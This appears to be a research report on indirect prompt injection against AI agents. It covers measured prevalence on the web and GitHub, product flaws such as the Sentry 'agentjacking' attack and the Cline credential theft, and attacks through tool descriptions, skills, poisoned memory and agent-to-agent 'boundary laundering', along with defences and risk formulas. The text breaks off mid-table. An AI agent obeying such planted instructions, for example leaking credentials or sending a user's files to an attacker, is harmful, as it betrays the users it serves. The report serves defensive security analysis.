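Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents are hijacked in real use. Tests record how an agent responds to an attack, but nobody counts how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary use. The available evidence consists of planted instructions found on the web, attempts detected by security products, weaknesses researchers have demonstrated in commercial products, and confirmed attacks that harmed someone. Planted instructions are easy to find, but most are harmless, and confirmed harm is rare.

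### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots, each covering 2 to 3 billion web pages. The researchers searched for wording typical of such instructions, used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks that change an assistant's tone, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of businesses, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number of texts aimed to steal data, and some tried to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page.

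The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the totals, so the rise could have been from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also didn't estimate what share of the instructions could have worked. It said only that the attempts at data theft were much less sophisticated than those in published research, and that the file-deleting example was unlikely to succeed.

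*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) does give totals. Its search of about half of the October 2025 archive, some 1.2 billion addresses, found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. These pages belonged to only 285 sites, and the same text appeared on 540 pages of one site. A site owner who adds a sentence to a page template can therefore raise the count as much as hundreds of separate attackers, so a 32% rise in detections need not mean 32% more attackers.

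Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the collection to 15,387 instructions. More than half were meant to make a model produce garbage, such as strings of random numbers. Thousands came from site owners who wanted to protect their content or expose bots. Only 13 were meant to obtain secret data. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

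Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such texts work by presenting 100 of them in four page formats each and asking 13 models to summarise the pages. Commercial closed models followed the planted instruction in 0.6% of runs, while small open models did so in up to 8% when they received the page as plain text. These rates are the closest available substitute for the share Google didn't give, but they include harmless instructions, and the models had no tools to misuse.

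Both searches relied on known wording, so they would have missed anything phrased in a new way. They also couldn't cover most pages behind a login, or sites that show an attack only to AI agents.

### Attacks on GitHub

Attackers have more to gain on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, because many projects there run agents that read messages from strangers. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), of the security company Radware, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that agents receive but GitHub hides from human readers. They found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI. Two thirds of these were projects' messages to their own agents, and only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, or one in every 3.3 million items searched.

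The 43 attacks were more deliberate than most of those on the open web. Of these, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project ran, such as one that sorts new bug reports. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied its configuration. The most common goal was to steal passwords and other credentials.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five current models with simulated tools. Four models never carried out a planted instruction. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in eight of the 43 attacks (19%), but in none after the hidden text was removed. Luna was the smallest and fastest of the five, and companies tend to choose small, fast models for agents that have to read every new report. Each model gave only one response per attack, and the real projects' agents may have had other models or safeguards, so the replay doesn't establish how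 many of the attacks worked when they were posted.

Hidden text steers some agents in live use. One project asks any agent that fills in its form to identify itself. The request is harmless, and the agent complied with it in the submission that Nakibly and Babo checked.

### What security companies detect

Security products can detect attacks that a web archive can't, such as those in private email. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed in October 2026. Fraudsters sent financial controllers fake invoices for around $88,000 and hid instructions for email agents in the same messages. The campaign shows that criminals are trying this, but hidden instructions have no effect unless the recipient uses an agent that reads them.

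Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that attackers were using planted instructions on the web. One scam page contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI ad checker approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker. It had little information about which attacks succeed, so it rated their severity by the attacker's goal. A crude attempt to delete a database therefore counts as critical, even if no current agent would obey it.

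Companies that report detecting these attacks usually sell protection against them, so they have a reason to publicise alarming examples. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers detections by one such company, Forcepoint, alongside Google's scan, and describes the web as filling up with traps. Google's own account is more restrained. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July another security company, Zscaler, found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. These reports are good evidence of what attackers have tried, but a company's customers are not a random sample of agent users.

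Automatic detection can also greatly exaggerate the number of attacks. In the GitHub study, two AI classifiers screened the hidden text in turn. Excluding text copied from projects' own templates, they labeled 1,019 items as attacks. Reviewers who read every item confirmed only 32 of these (3%) and found 11 more attacks that the classifiers had put in another category. The unreviewed count was therefore more than 20 times the true number of attacks in that material.

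### Weaknesses in products on sale

Security researchers regularly show that they can hijack commercial agents. In June 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that websites publish the key needed to send Sentry an error report, so anyone can submit a false report. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent read the false report, mistook the attacker's planted instructions for advice from Sentry, and ran the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges.

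Tenet reported that the attack worked against more than 100 real targets and succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't stop the attack. The success rate is far above those in most of Anthropic's tests, perhaps because following advice about an error is close to what the user asked for. Shopping agents were also easiest to hijack when the attacker's goal resembled the user's.

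Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use to send them false reports. This is not the number hijacked, and some of these organisations may have no coding agent connected to Sentry. Muncaster reports no fix. Tenet advised companies to check which of their agents' tools return untrusted data and what prevents that data from triggering code.

In July, four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days, one of them involving poisoned memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts some built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether the click was real, so any other browser extension the user had installed could fake one and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed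 the assistant to act without asking, this happened silently. The attack needs no planted text, so training the model to resist injections wouldn't prevent it. The direct fix is ordinary code that rejects fake clicks.

A weakness can also affect people who never gave an agent permission to do anything risky. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant of bunq, a bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could show the customer a convincing phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, sells security for AI agents and helped bunq secure the assistant.

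Demonstrations like these show that an attack was possible at a particular time, but not how often criminals used it. They are also a poor sample of products, because researchers choose what to attack and are more likely to publish when they succeed.

### The attack on Cline

An attack in February 2026 did reach users. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how someone published an unauthorised version of the company's command-line coding agent. In December 2025, Cline had set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on.

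The sorting agent had no permission to change Cline's code. But it shared temporary storage with the process that publishes new versions, and an attacker who hijacked the agent could use that storage to get the publishing credentials. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January. Cline didn't act until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active.

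On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish a version of Cline's program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' machines. Cline replaced the version about eight hours later. A security company quoted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says Cline's program is downloaded around 90,000 times a week. At a steady pace, that would be about 4,300 downloads in eight hours, though automated systems may account for many of them.

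Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data and describes the harm as low. The attacker could have used the same credential to deliver malicious code but chose not to. The post-mortem confirms the weakness and the misuse of the credential, and an outside investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, connects the two. It concludes that an attacker found Khan's test before Khan published it and used prompt injection to steal the credentials.

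Cline has since made changes that don't depend on a model recognising an attack. It removed its sorting agents, and says any future ones will have read-only access and be unable to run commands. It also separated its publishing process from the shared storage and stopped using long-lived credentials for the service the attacker published through.

Few other public cases have a named victim and a detailed account of how the hijacking led to harm, and even fewer have a documented financial loss.

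### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Tests estimate how often attacks succeed, but the real-world rate of hijacking also depends on how often agents encounter attacks, which nobody has measured across agents in real use. Counting planted instructions isn't enough, because the harm depends on how many agents read them. One planted review of a popular product might reach thousands of agents and do more harm than a thousand malicious pages that no agent visits. Khodayari and colleagues found that planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, so a typical visit is probably safer than the average across all pages suggests.

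Exposure to attacks also varies greatly with the agent's job. The table includes a résumé study that Nakibly and Babo cite. The table's rows count different things, since most instructions on web pages are not attacks.

| What the agent reads | What researchers counted | Frequency per million |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Pages with any planted instruction | About 8 |
| GitHub reports, code changes and comments | Hidden attacks on another party's agent | About 0.3 |
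| Résumés | Résumés with hidden injections | About 10,000 |

An average can mislead even within one setting, because attackers don't choose projects at random. An agent that read 1,000 random GitHub items a day would come across a hidden attack about once in nine years, but Google's Gemini CLI project received four of the 43 attacks in less than six months.

The GitHub count is also incomplete because it covers only hidden text. Cline's post-mortem describes an attack through the title of a bug report, which anyone can see, so the study would not have counted it.

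Companies have no common system for reporting hijacked agents, and a company that discovers a hijacking may prefer to keep it quiet. The AI Incident Database relies largely on what others make public, so an incident that nobody wrote about would have no entry. Its entry on Cline draws on five reports, including Cline's own.

Many victims may not know that anything happened, because a hijacked agent can still finish the user's task. The Cline attack was discovered because the attacker published an altered version of the software, which others could inspect. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software packages, detected it 14 minutes after it appeared. If the attacker had only copied the credentials and never used them, Cline might not have found out.

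### Good defences or few attackers?

The small number of confirmed cases could mean that defences work and that companies have been careful about what they let agents do. The GitHub replay supports this view, since four of five current models ignored attacks written by real people, some for a particular agent. The number of attacks on GitHub also showed no clear upward trend between June and September 2026, although the site's monthly volume of new bug reports and code changes grew by 55%.

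Attackers may also have barely started. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and AI is making attacks cheaper to run. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. Tenet's results suggest that some agents would be vulnerable to such tools.

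The low count of hijackings on the open web probably has more to do with a lack of serious attempts than with good defences, at least for now. If defences were the main reason, researchers should be finding many capable attacks that fail. They have mostly found pranks, experiments and notices from site owners, so the low count is little evidence of how well defences work. Serious attempts won't necessarily surge, because criminals may keep to ordinary phishing and stolen passwords for as long as those pay better.

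Both explanations also assume that the number of confirmed cases roughly reflects the actual number. Companies that run agents could test this by publishing how many attacks their agents encountered and how many succeeded. If capable attacks became common while successful ones stayed rare, that would be much stronger evidence that the defences work.

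## What new ways in do tools, memory and other agents open?

The planted texts described so far mostly work while an agent is reading the page or message that contains them. Agents now install tools from outside suppliers, keep notes between sessions and delegate work to other agents. Each of these lets an attacker's text reach a model by a route that some existing guardrails don't cover.

### Tools and add-ons

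A tool gives an agent something new to read or do. Many tools come from outside companies, and agents often connect to them through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The harness puts each tool's description in the prompt, so whoever writes the description can include instructions that reach the model before it reads any email or web page.

Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* demonstrates this on Amazon's platform for running agents. A malicious tool's description makes the agent call the tool at the end of every interaction and pass it the user's request and the agent's response. The tool then sends both to the attacker's storage. In one scenario, the agent is a chief financial officer's personal assistant and is connected to the company's Salesforce account.

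A detector that screens only what tools return would miss this attack, because it is in the tool's description. CaMeL's fixed plan wouldn't stop it either. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a secure agent as one whose plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, and they count tool descriptions as trusted. CaMeL's planner reads whatever the tool's supplier wrote, though it never reads a stranger's email. A policy on where private data may go could still block the theft.

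*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured how well such attacks work on a test system of six agents. Instructions planted in tool descriptions succeeded in 42% of attempts, nearly as often as those planted in documents (48%). These rates are high partly because the models date from 2024 and the paper reports the worst result among three models.

Add-on skills carry a similar risk. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a job. The agent is supposed to follow these instructions, so a malicious one looks to the model like the rest.

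Inspecting an add-on before installing it helps only if the add-on doesn't change afterwards. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini that let an attacker silently swap a trusted plugin for a malicious one. The agents were meant to install only one exact version of each plugin's code, but they accepted the replacement. AIR, which sells scanners for add-ons, says plugin marketplaces can't fix the flaw and users must update their agents. The attack doesn't depend on fooling the model, so training the model to resist injections wouldn't stop it.

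### Why the channel matters

The route an attack takes can matter more than which model receives it. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a real server. They gave it live test accounts for email and three chat services, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. They ran 169 attacks with goals such as stealing private files, turning off the firewall or transferring money. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against each of five models.

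| Channel | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Online tutorials | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All channels | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

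Zhao and colleagues traced much of the group-chat result to the harness. By default, anyone in a group can address OpenClaw, and the harness gives their messages the same role in the prompt as the owner's. Emails and files arrive in a separate role for tool results. A model trained to distrust tool results therefore had no reliable sign that a stranger was speaking. Anthropic's guide to Opus 5.5 warns of the same problem with text that a user pastes into a chat.

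A harness developer can fix this without changing the model, either by giving group messages a lower-ranking role or by withholding sensitive tools while the agent handles those messages.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the channel, because the attacks and the user's requests also varied. The group-chat attacks were plain requests to the agent, which makes them close to direct injection, while the attacks in emails, documents and tutorials used ten different disguises. In the document tests, the user asked the agent to complete every item on a to-do list that included items added by the attacker. That may be why four of the models did worse with documents than with email. It doesn't explain why the attacks in tutorials were so ineffective, since the user asked the agent to follow the tutorials as well.

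In the repository attacks, the malicious instructions were instead in program code, which ran when the agent installed or loaded the package. A detector looking for suspicious sentences would have found none. Zhao and colleagues treat this result as a warning about severity, because four cases are too few to estimate a rate.

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of channels. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.6, 15 were in group chat. Keeping the agent out of group chats would have lowered its rate from 10.7% to 1.9%. Without group chat, GPT-5.3-Codex's rate would be 20.1%.

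A check on the agent's actions can cover every channel, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker's text arrived. Zhao and colleagues added a text filter and a set of coded rules that allow each tool call, block it or hold it for a person to review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack reached its goal. On ordinary tasks, the rules held or blocked only nine of 899 tool calls. But the researchers had written seven of the rules for the resources their attacks targeted, so the result is only weak evidence that these defenses would stop attacks a developer hasn't foreseen.

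### Memory

An agent with memory saves notes from one session, and the harness adds them to the prompt in later ones. This lets the agent remember a user's preferences or resume an unfinished job. An attacker who gets one false note into memory may never need to reach the agent again, because the harness can add that note to later prompts too.

Suppose an attacker's email leads an email agent to save a note that the user's accountant has a new address. The user deletes the email, but the note remains. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to send the accountant some tax documents, and the agent sends them to the attacker. The user did ask for the documents to go to the accountant, and the note contains no command for a detector to flag.

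Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* showed that indirect prompt injection can silently plant malicious instructions in the long-term memory of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that the session in which the attacker plants the instructions and the one in which the agent follows them can both look normal. Nothing harmful happens when the agent saves the instructions, and their source may be gone by the time the agent uses them.

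Guardrails that apply to one session can miss an attack that arrives through memory. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, limits only what an agent combines within one session. An agent that opens private files and sends email seems to comply if it reads nothing from strangers in that session, but its memory may contain a stranger's text from last month. The developer has to treat memory as untrusted or have the harness store each note's origin with it. A system like CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, loses that protection if it saves the note without its origin.

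An attacker can plant an entry in an agent's memory without being able to write to it directly. Chu cites MINJA, an attack published in 2025 that uses only ordinary queries and relies on the agent to save the entry, which it did 98.2% of the time. A planted entry does harm only if the harness later retrieves it and the model acts on it. Such an attack is most dangerous where several users share one memory, because one user's queries can then affect another's results.

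A stored entry also gives the attacker repeated attempts for free. If the harness retrieves it in 30 later sessions and the model has a 2% chance of acting on it each time, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^30 ≈ 45%

The numbers are invented, and the true figure would probably be lower, because a model that ignores a note once is likely to ignore it again. Limiting how many messages a stranger can send wouldn't lower the figure, because the attacker sent only one.

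Published tests provide little evidence about attacks that build up across sessions. Chu reviewed 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 and found no benchmark for them. Only one person classified the papers, and newer benchmarks may exist.

Attackers can also exploit what an agent has forgotten. When a conversation gets long, the harness condenses its history and may lose details. In one LivePI technique, the attacker falsely claims that the user approved an action before the history was condensed. If the agent can no longer see the original conversation, it can't check the claim against it. The claim could instead be checked against a separate log of approvals that only the harness can write to.

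### When one agent instructs another

In some systems, a coordinating agent receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialist agents, each of which treats the coordinator as its user. This creates a new problem, because text that one agent handled as data can reach the next as an instruction.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents running on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. The applicants' records were in a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The attack unfolded in three steps:

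1. A database agent fetched the records. CaMeL kept the planted instruction away from the model that planned this agent's actions.
2. The coordinator had the records summarised and put the summary in a request to the agent that sends messages. CaMeL hid the text from the coordinator's planner too.
3. The messaging agent's planner read the whole request as its user's words. It planned to send Julie the summary and then email it to the attacker.

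The researchers call this boundary laundering, and they prove that it can occur in any hierarchy of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted text. The agent with that tool must have another agent below or above it. If the other agent is below, a user can ask the upper agent to use the tool and write the lower agent's instruction from the result. If the other agent is above, it can call the lower agent to get the text, then call it again with an instruction based on the answer. In both cases, untrusted text shapes an agent's plan.

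The proof assumes that agents can combine any two tools in this way. It shows that at least one request is exploitable, but that request may be rare. In the paper's benchmark, attacks on teams of individually protected agents succeeded only 0.2% of the time on average.

Their extended version of CaMeL, which stopped these attacks too, splits each message between agents into two channels. One carries the instruction, and the other carries data that the receiving agent's planner can't read. Ordinary code rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This design reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 3.2 percentage points more than protecting each agent separately did, and by 0.85 points more for the two strongest models.

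A filter at the edge of a system doesn't check the messages that agents inside the system send one another. In Paul and Nandy's test, attacks carried by such messages succeeded 31% of the time. The rate fell to 2.8% when each agent signed its messages and recorded where their contents came from. The signature alone can't explain the drop, because it proves only which agent sent a message, and a hijacked agent can sign an attacker's text. Signing works better against messages faked to look as if they came from a trusted source, and the test included some of these.

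### AgentCorruption

An attacker who takes over one agent may be able to reach others without sending them any text. In October 2026, Zenity Labs published an attack it calls AgentCorruption, which affected Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform companies use to run their agents. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), a summary of The Decoder's report, describes two separate weaknesses.

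One was a direct prompt injection, since the attacker was the agent's user. The researchers messaged an agent that anyone could chat with, and got it to use its web tool to request its own temporary cloud credentials and hand them over.

The other weakness was in the default permissions, which allowed each agent to read, change and delete every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. With one agent's credentials, an attacker could download the other agents' code, read their private conversations and alter their long-term memory. None of this required injecting prompts into the other agents, so their resistance to injection gave no protection.

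The spread was therefore an ordinary failure of least privilege. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, says that only the opening step was new and that cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern for years. Unit 42 had already reported the excessive permissions, and Amazon responded by warning in its documentation that the default roles were meant for development and testing.

According to Cornelißen, the first step of the attack has been harder since February. Zenity found that Amazon narrowed the default permissions sometime between June and the end of September. Amazon doesn't regard the problem as a vulnerability. Customers can set narrower permissions, but those who keep the defaults depend on Amazon's choice. With narrower permissions, the same injection would have compromised only one agent.

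A compromised agent can also endanger other agents without prompt injection. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports a flaw that the security company Varonis found in Google's platform for building chatbots. Someone with basic permissions could insert malicious code into an agent. The code would run in an environment shared by every agent in the project, so one compromised agent could potentially control the rest. Google fixed the flaw between April and June 2026.

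### Can splitting up the work contain the damage?

Dividing work among agents can also improve security, because each agent needs fewer permissions. An agent that reads strangers' documents doesn't need a tool for sending money. Paul and Nandy limited each agent's tools to its role and enforced them outside the model. These limits stopped every attempt in their test to use a tool outside an agent's role.

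Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar benefit when they repeated a published attack in which public data leads a database agent to open private records. The attack failed in all five trials with CaMeL on each agent, but five trials are too few to show that it would rarely succeed.

Separate agents limit the damage only if the boundaries between them hold. In the job-applicant attack, the agent that read the database had no tool for sending email, but the data still leaked through an agent that did. A team of agents can therefore have all three of Willison's dangerous capabilities even when no single agent does. In Paul and Nandy's test, role limits alone cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 34% and had no effect on attacks through messages between agents.

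Combining role limits with signed messages, screening at each agent's boundary and a monitor for unusual communication worked much better. Paul and Nandy report that the attacks' overall success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their results for each type of attack imply an average of about 3.2%, so the 4.2% may be a mistake, but the reduction is large either way. They didn't revise the attacks to get past the new defences, and an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often.

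### Rules enforced between agents

When agents belong to different companies, no company can be sure how well the others have secured theirs. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) proposes enforcing rules at the point where one agent's action affects another. Each action becomes a signed entry in a record that all the parties hold, and code checks the action against the rules before it takes effect.

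They tested this in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate or rob one another and set fire to buildings. Signing the actions without enforcing any rules made no meaningful difference to crime. When code blocked the four criminal actions, the agents attempted 124 crimes across eight runs and none succeeded.

Punishment worked much less well. In one set of runs, an agent instructed to create conflict committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. After a penalty, the offender typically committed another crime within one simulated hour. Punishment may likewise fail to change a hijacked agent's goal, whereas a rule that blocks an action applies whatever the goal is.

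The most informative experiment divided the agents among three organisations. In some runs, the organisation hosting the system cheated by letting its own agents break the rules, deleting the evidence and falsely accusing others. Its agents committed 71 crimes, and all 55 false accusations led to penalties for innocent agents. When the other organisations checked every entry in the shared record themselves, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false penalties. With an honest host, central enforcement prevented crime just as well, so the shared record adds protection mainly when the parties can't trust the host.

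These results are weaker evidence about real attacks. Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't test prompt injection, and the agents couldn't attack the record or the code that checked it. Some of the findings also follow from the design, since an agent can't commit a crime if code refuses every criminal action. The researchers were testing their own system, although they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

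Rules like these also can't filter messages by meaning, so an agent in the town could still use a permitted message to mislead another agent or persuade it to do something harmful. In a real company, a hijacked agent could send a colleague's agent a properly signed message saying a supplier has changed its bank details. The rules would allow the message, and the receiving agent would still have to find out whether it was true.

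## Do security threats grow as agents become more complex?

Many security experts assume that threats grow as agents become more complex. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers of the spring 2025 competition wrote that greater autonomy "significantly increases the attack surface". The Frontier Model Forum says that each tool adds to an agent's exposure as well as its abilities. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency and one of the six agencies behind the guidance on agent adoption, says that connections between agents also increase the attack surface, and that one compromise does more damage when an agent has too many permissions. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) call it "in principle, unsurprising" that several agents are harder to secure than one.

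These statements combine four different claims about more complex agents:

- Attackers have more places to plant text.
- The agent comes across planted text more often.
- A given attack is more likely to work.
- A successful attack does more damage.

The claim about places is true almost by definition, since every outside tool, stored note or extra agent is one more place. The other three claims need evidence, and not all of them depend on complexity.

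Complexity here means the number of tools, steps, stored notes and agents in a system. Capability is how well the model does difficult work, and autonomy is how much it may do without asking. An email agent becomes more complex if it gets a calendar tool, more capable if it gets a newer model, and more autonomous if it may send messages without approval. Developers often make all three changes at once, but they can have opposite effects on security. The newer model may be better at resisting instructions planted in the text it reads, while letting the agent send messages without approval removes a check.

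### A model of exposure

Suppose an agent reads n pieces of outside text, a share q of them are malicious, and each malicious one succeeds with probability p. If the pieces are independent, the chance of at least one hijacking is:

1 − (1 − qp)^n

In a hypothetical case where an agent processes 1,000 items a day, one item in 10,000 is malicious, and 2% of malicious items succeed in hijacking the agent, it has about a 0.2% chance of being hijacked each day. A user running one agent could expect a hijacking roughly every 500 days, but a company running 10,000 such agents could expect 20 a day.

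When qp is this small, the chance is close to n × q × p, so a fall in p can cancel out a rise in n. If the next version of the agent reads ten times as much, p has to fall from 2% to 0.2% to keep the risk the same. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, the attack success rate per attempt fell roughly fiftyfold between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, which would offset a fiftyfold increase in reading if it held in real use. But developers don't control q, and attackers may plant more text as agents become more worthwhile targets.

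Damage adds a fourth factor. If each hijacking costs L on average, then:

expected loss per day = n × q × p × L

With L at $500, the example agent's expected loss is $1 a day. Suppose its successor reads ten times as much, resists attacks ten times as well and has access to ten times as much money. Hijackings are no more frequent, but the expected loss rises to $10 a day. The increase comes from the agent's access to more money, and an agent with a single payment tool could have the same problem.

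### When many agents fail together

Hijackings would average 20 a day whether or not the attacks are independent, but independence affects when they happen. Suppose all 10,000 agents run on the same model and read a page containing text that can hijack any agent running on that model. If this happens once every 500 days, the average is still 20 a day, but the company would go 499 days without a hijacking and then lose control of every agent at once.

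In the 2025 competition, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially those from the same developer, and the organisers warned of correlated failures across different systems. Running agents on two related models may therefore add little protection.

For a single agent, the formula can overestimate the risk, because when one attempt fails, others with similar text tend to fail too. It also treats q as fixed, but attackers choose their targets, so giving an agent access to a bank account may raise q as well as L.

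### Do longer tasks make attacks more likely to work?

In the model so far, p does not depend on complexity. Testing that requires changing the task while keeping the language model and the attack the same. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to this for task length in *Where You Inject Matters*. They joined standard coding tasks into longer jobs and planted instructions with the same seven goals in files the agent would read. They counted only cases in which the agent had read the planted text. The agent apparently ran on GPT-5.4, as in their other coding tests.

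| Tasks in each job | Number of jobs | Attack success once read | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 23.8% | 20.7–27.2% |
| 2–3 | 10 | 12.2% | 10.5–14.1% |
| 4–5 | 10 | 10.7% | 9.3–12.1% |

Attacks were less than half as likely to succeed in the longest jobs as in the shortest, possibly because an agent with more work to do gives less attention to an unrelated instruction. But the jobs also contained different tasks, so length may not explain the whole difference.

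A longer job still gives the agent more to read. If each task exposes it to the same amount of outside text, a job of 4.5 tasks carries about twice the risk of a single task:

4.5 × 10.7% / 23.8% ≈ 2.0

The user runs more risk in total, but less than half as much for each task completed.

A smaller experiment, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), shows that attacks can fail because the agent never reaches the planted text. It tested a GPT-4o-mini agent in 20 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 60% of them when the text was in the first tool result, 20% when it was in the second and 10% when it was in the third. Much of the decline came from runs in which the agent finished before reaching the text. When the agent did reach it, attacks succeeded in 12 of 18, 4 of 7 and 2 of 7 runs, which are too few to establish that later text is less likely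 to hijack an agent that reads it. No attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, wherever the text was placed. Guo and colleagues also had an agent read four sources in every possible order, over 1,440 runs, and the order made little difference.

Rashidi also varied how many turns the agent could take, but the paper's accounts of the results conflict. The abstract reports no effect, while the overview of the experiments gives a success rate of 10% with three turns and 65% with five or seven.

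Other evidence on length is less direct. In *AgentDyn* (2026), attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded most often in runs of about six steps and less often in shorter or longer ones. But the experiment did not fix the length of runs in advance, and a hijacking can itself add steps or cut a run short. By contrast, injections in *LongPIBench* (2026) remained highly effective in long texts, and many defences that had worked on short texts failed. However, this benchmark tested models reading documents, not agents using tools.

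### Attacks that build up over time

Those experiments each planted one instruction in one place. When an agent works for longer, an attacker can also split an attack into several steps that each look harmless. In *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, the success rate rose as the attacker got more turns. For one type of attack on the open model Qwen-3, it reached about 90% by the third turn. The number of turns reflects the attacker's effort more than the length of the user's task, but an agent that keeps running gives attackers more turns to use.

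*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 496 tasks, with working tools inside isolated containers. Averaged across the models, harmful outcomes occurred in 9% of tests with indirect injection, 42% with poisoned memory and 62% with malicious skills. The memory and skill tests began after the attacker had already got the false note or malicious skill into the system, so these figures don't mean that adding skills makes an agent seven times as risky. If an attacker could plant the false note only one time in five, the 42% would become about 8%.

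A better test of accumulation compares two kinds of attack by a malicious user. The user can make a harmful request directly, or can first plant something in the agent's memory or install a poisoned skill, then trigger it in a later session with a request that looks harmless. Averaged across the 12 models, direct requests led to harmful outcomes 35% of the time, while attacks spread over several sessions did so 51% of the time.

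The rate was higher for 11 of the 12 models. It more than doubled for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 23.9% to 50.7%, but fell slightly for Claude Opus 4.6, from 28.3% to 24.7%.

This is the best evidence that complexity can raise p, though it has limits. The attacker was the user, so these were not hijackings. The two sets of attacks differed. An automated attacker developed 46 of the 77 longer attacks from the direct requests, but experts wrote the other 31 separately. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged every result, including its own.

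### More tools

It is unclear whether giving an agent more tools makes a given attack more likely to work, because no controlled study seems to have tested this. Such a study would test one model on the same task, against the same attack, with, say, 5, 20 and 100 tools available.

There is better evidence that where an agent reads a malicious instruction affects whether it obeys. Guo and colleagues planted the same instruction, to copy a protected system file, in different places. An agent running on GPT-5.4 obeyed 2% of the time when the instruction was in a code file, 17% when it was in a project's README file, which normally explains how to use the code, and 100% when it was in a tool's description. One tool from a malicious supplier may therefore add more risk than dozens of ordinary data files.

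### More agents

Hagag and colleagues compared one agent with teams of agents running on the same model. In most of the teams, a coordinator divided the user's request among other agents. The researchers tested browser use, programming and desktop use, and counted how often the system completed a harmful request. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Arrangement | Browser | Programming | Desktop |
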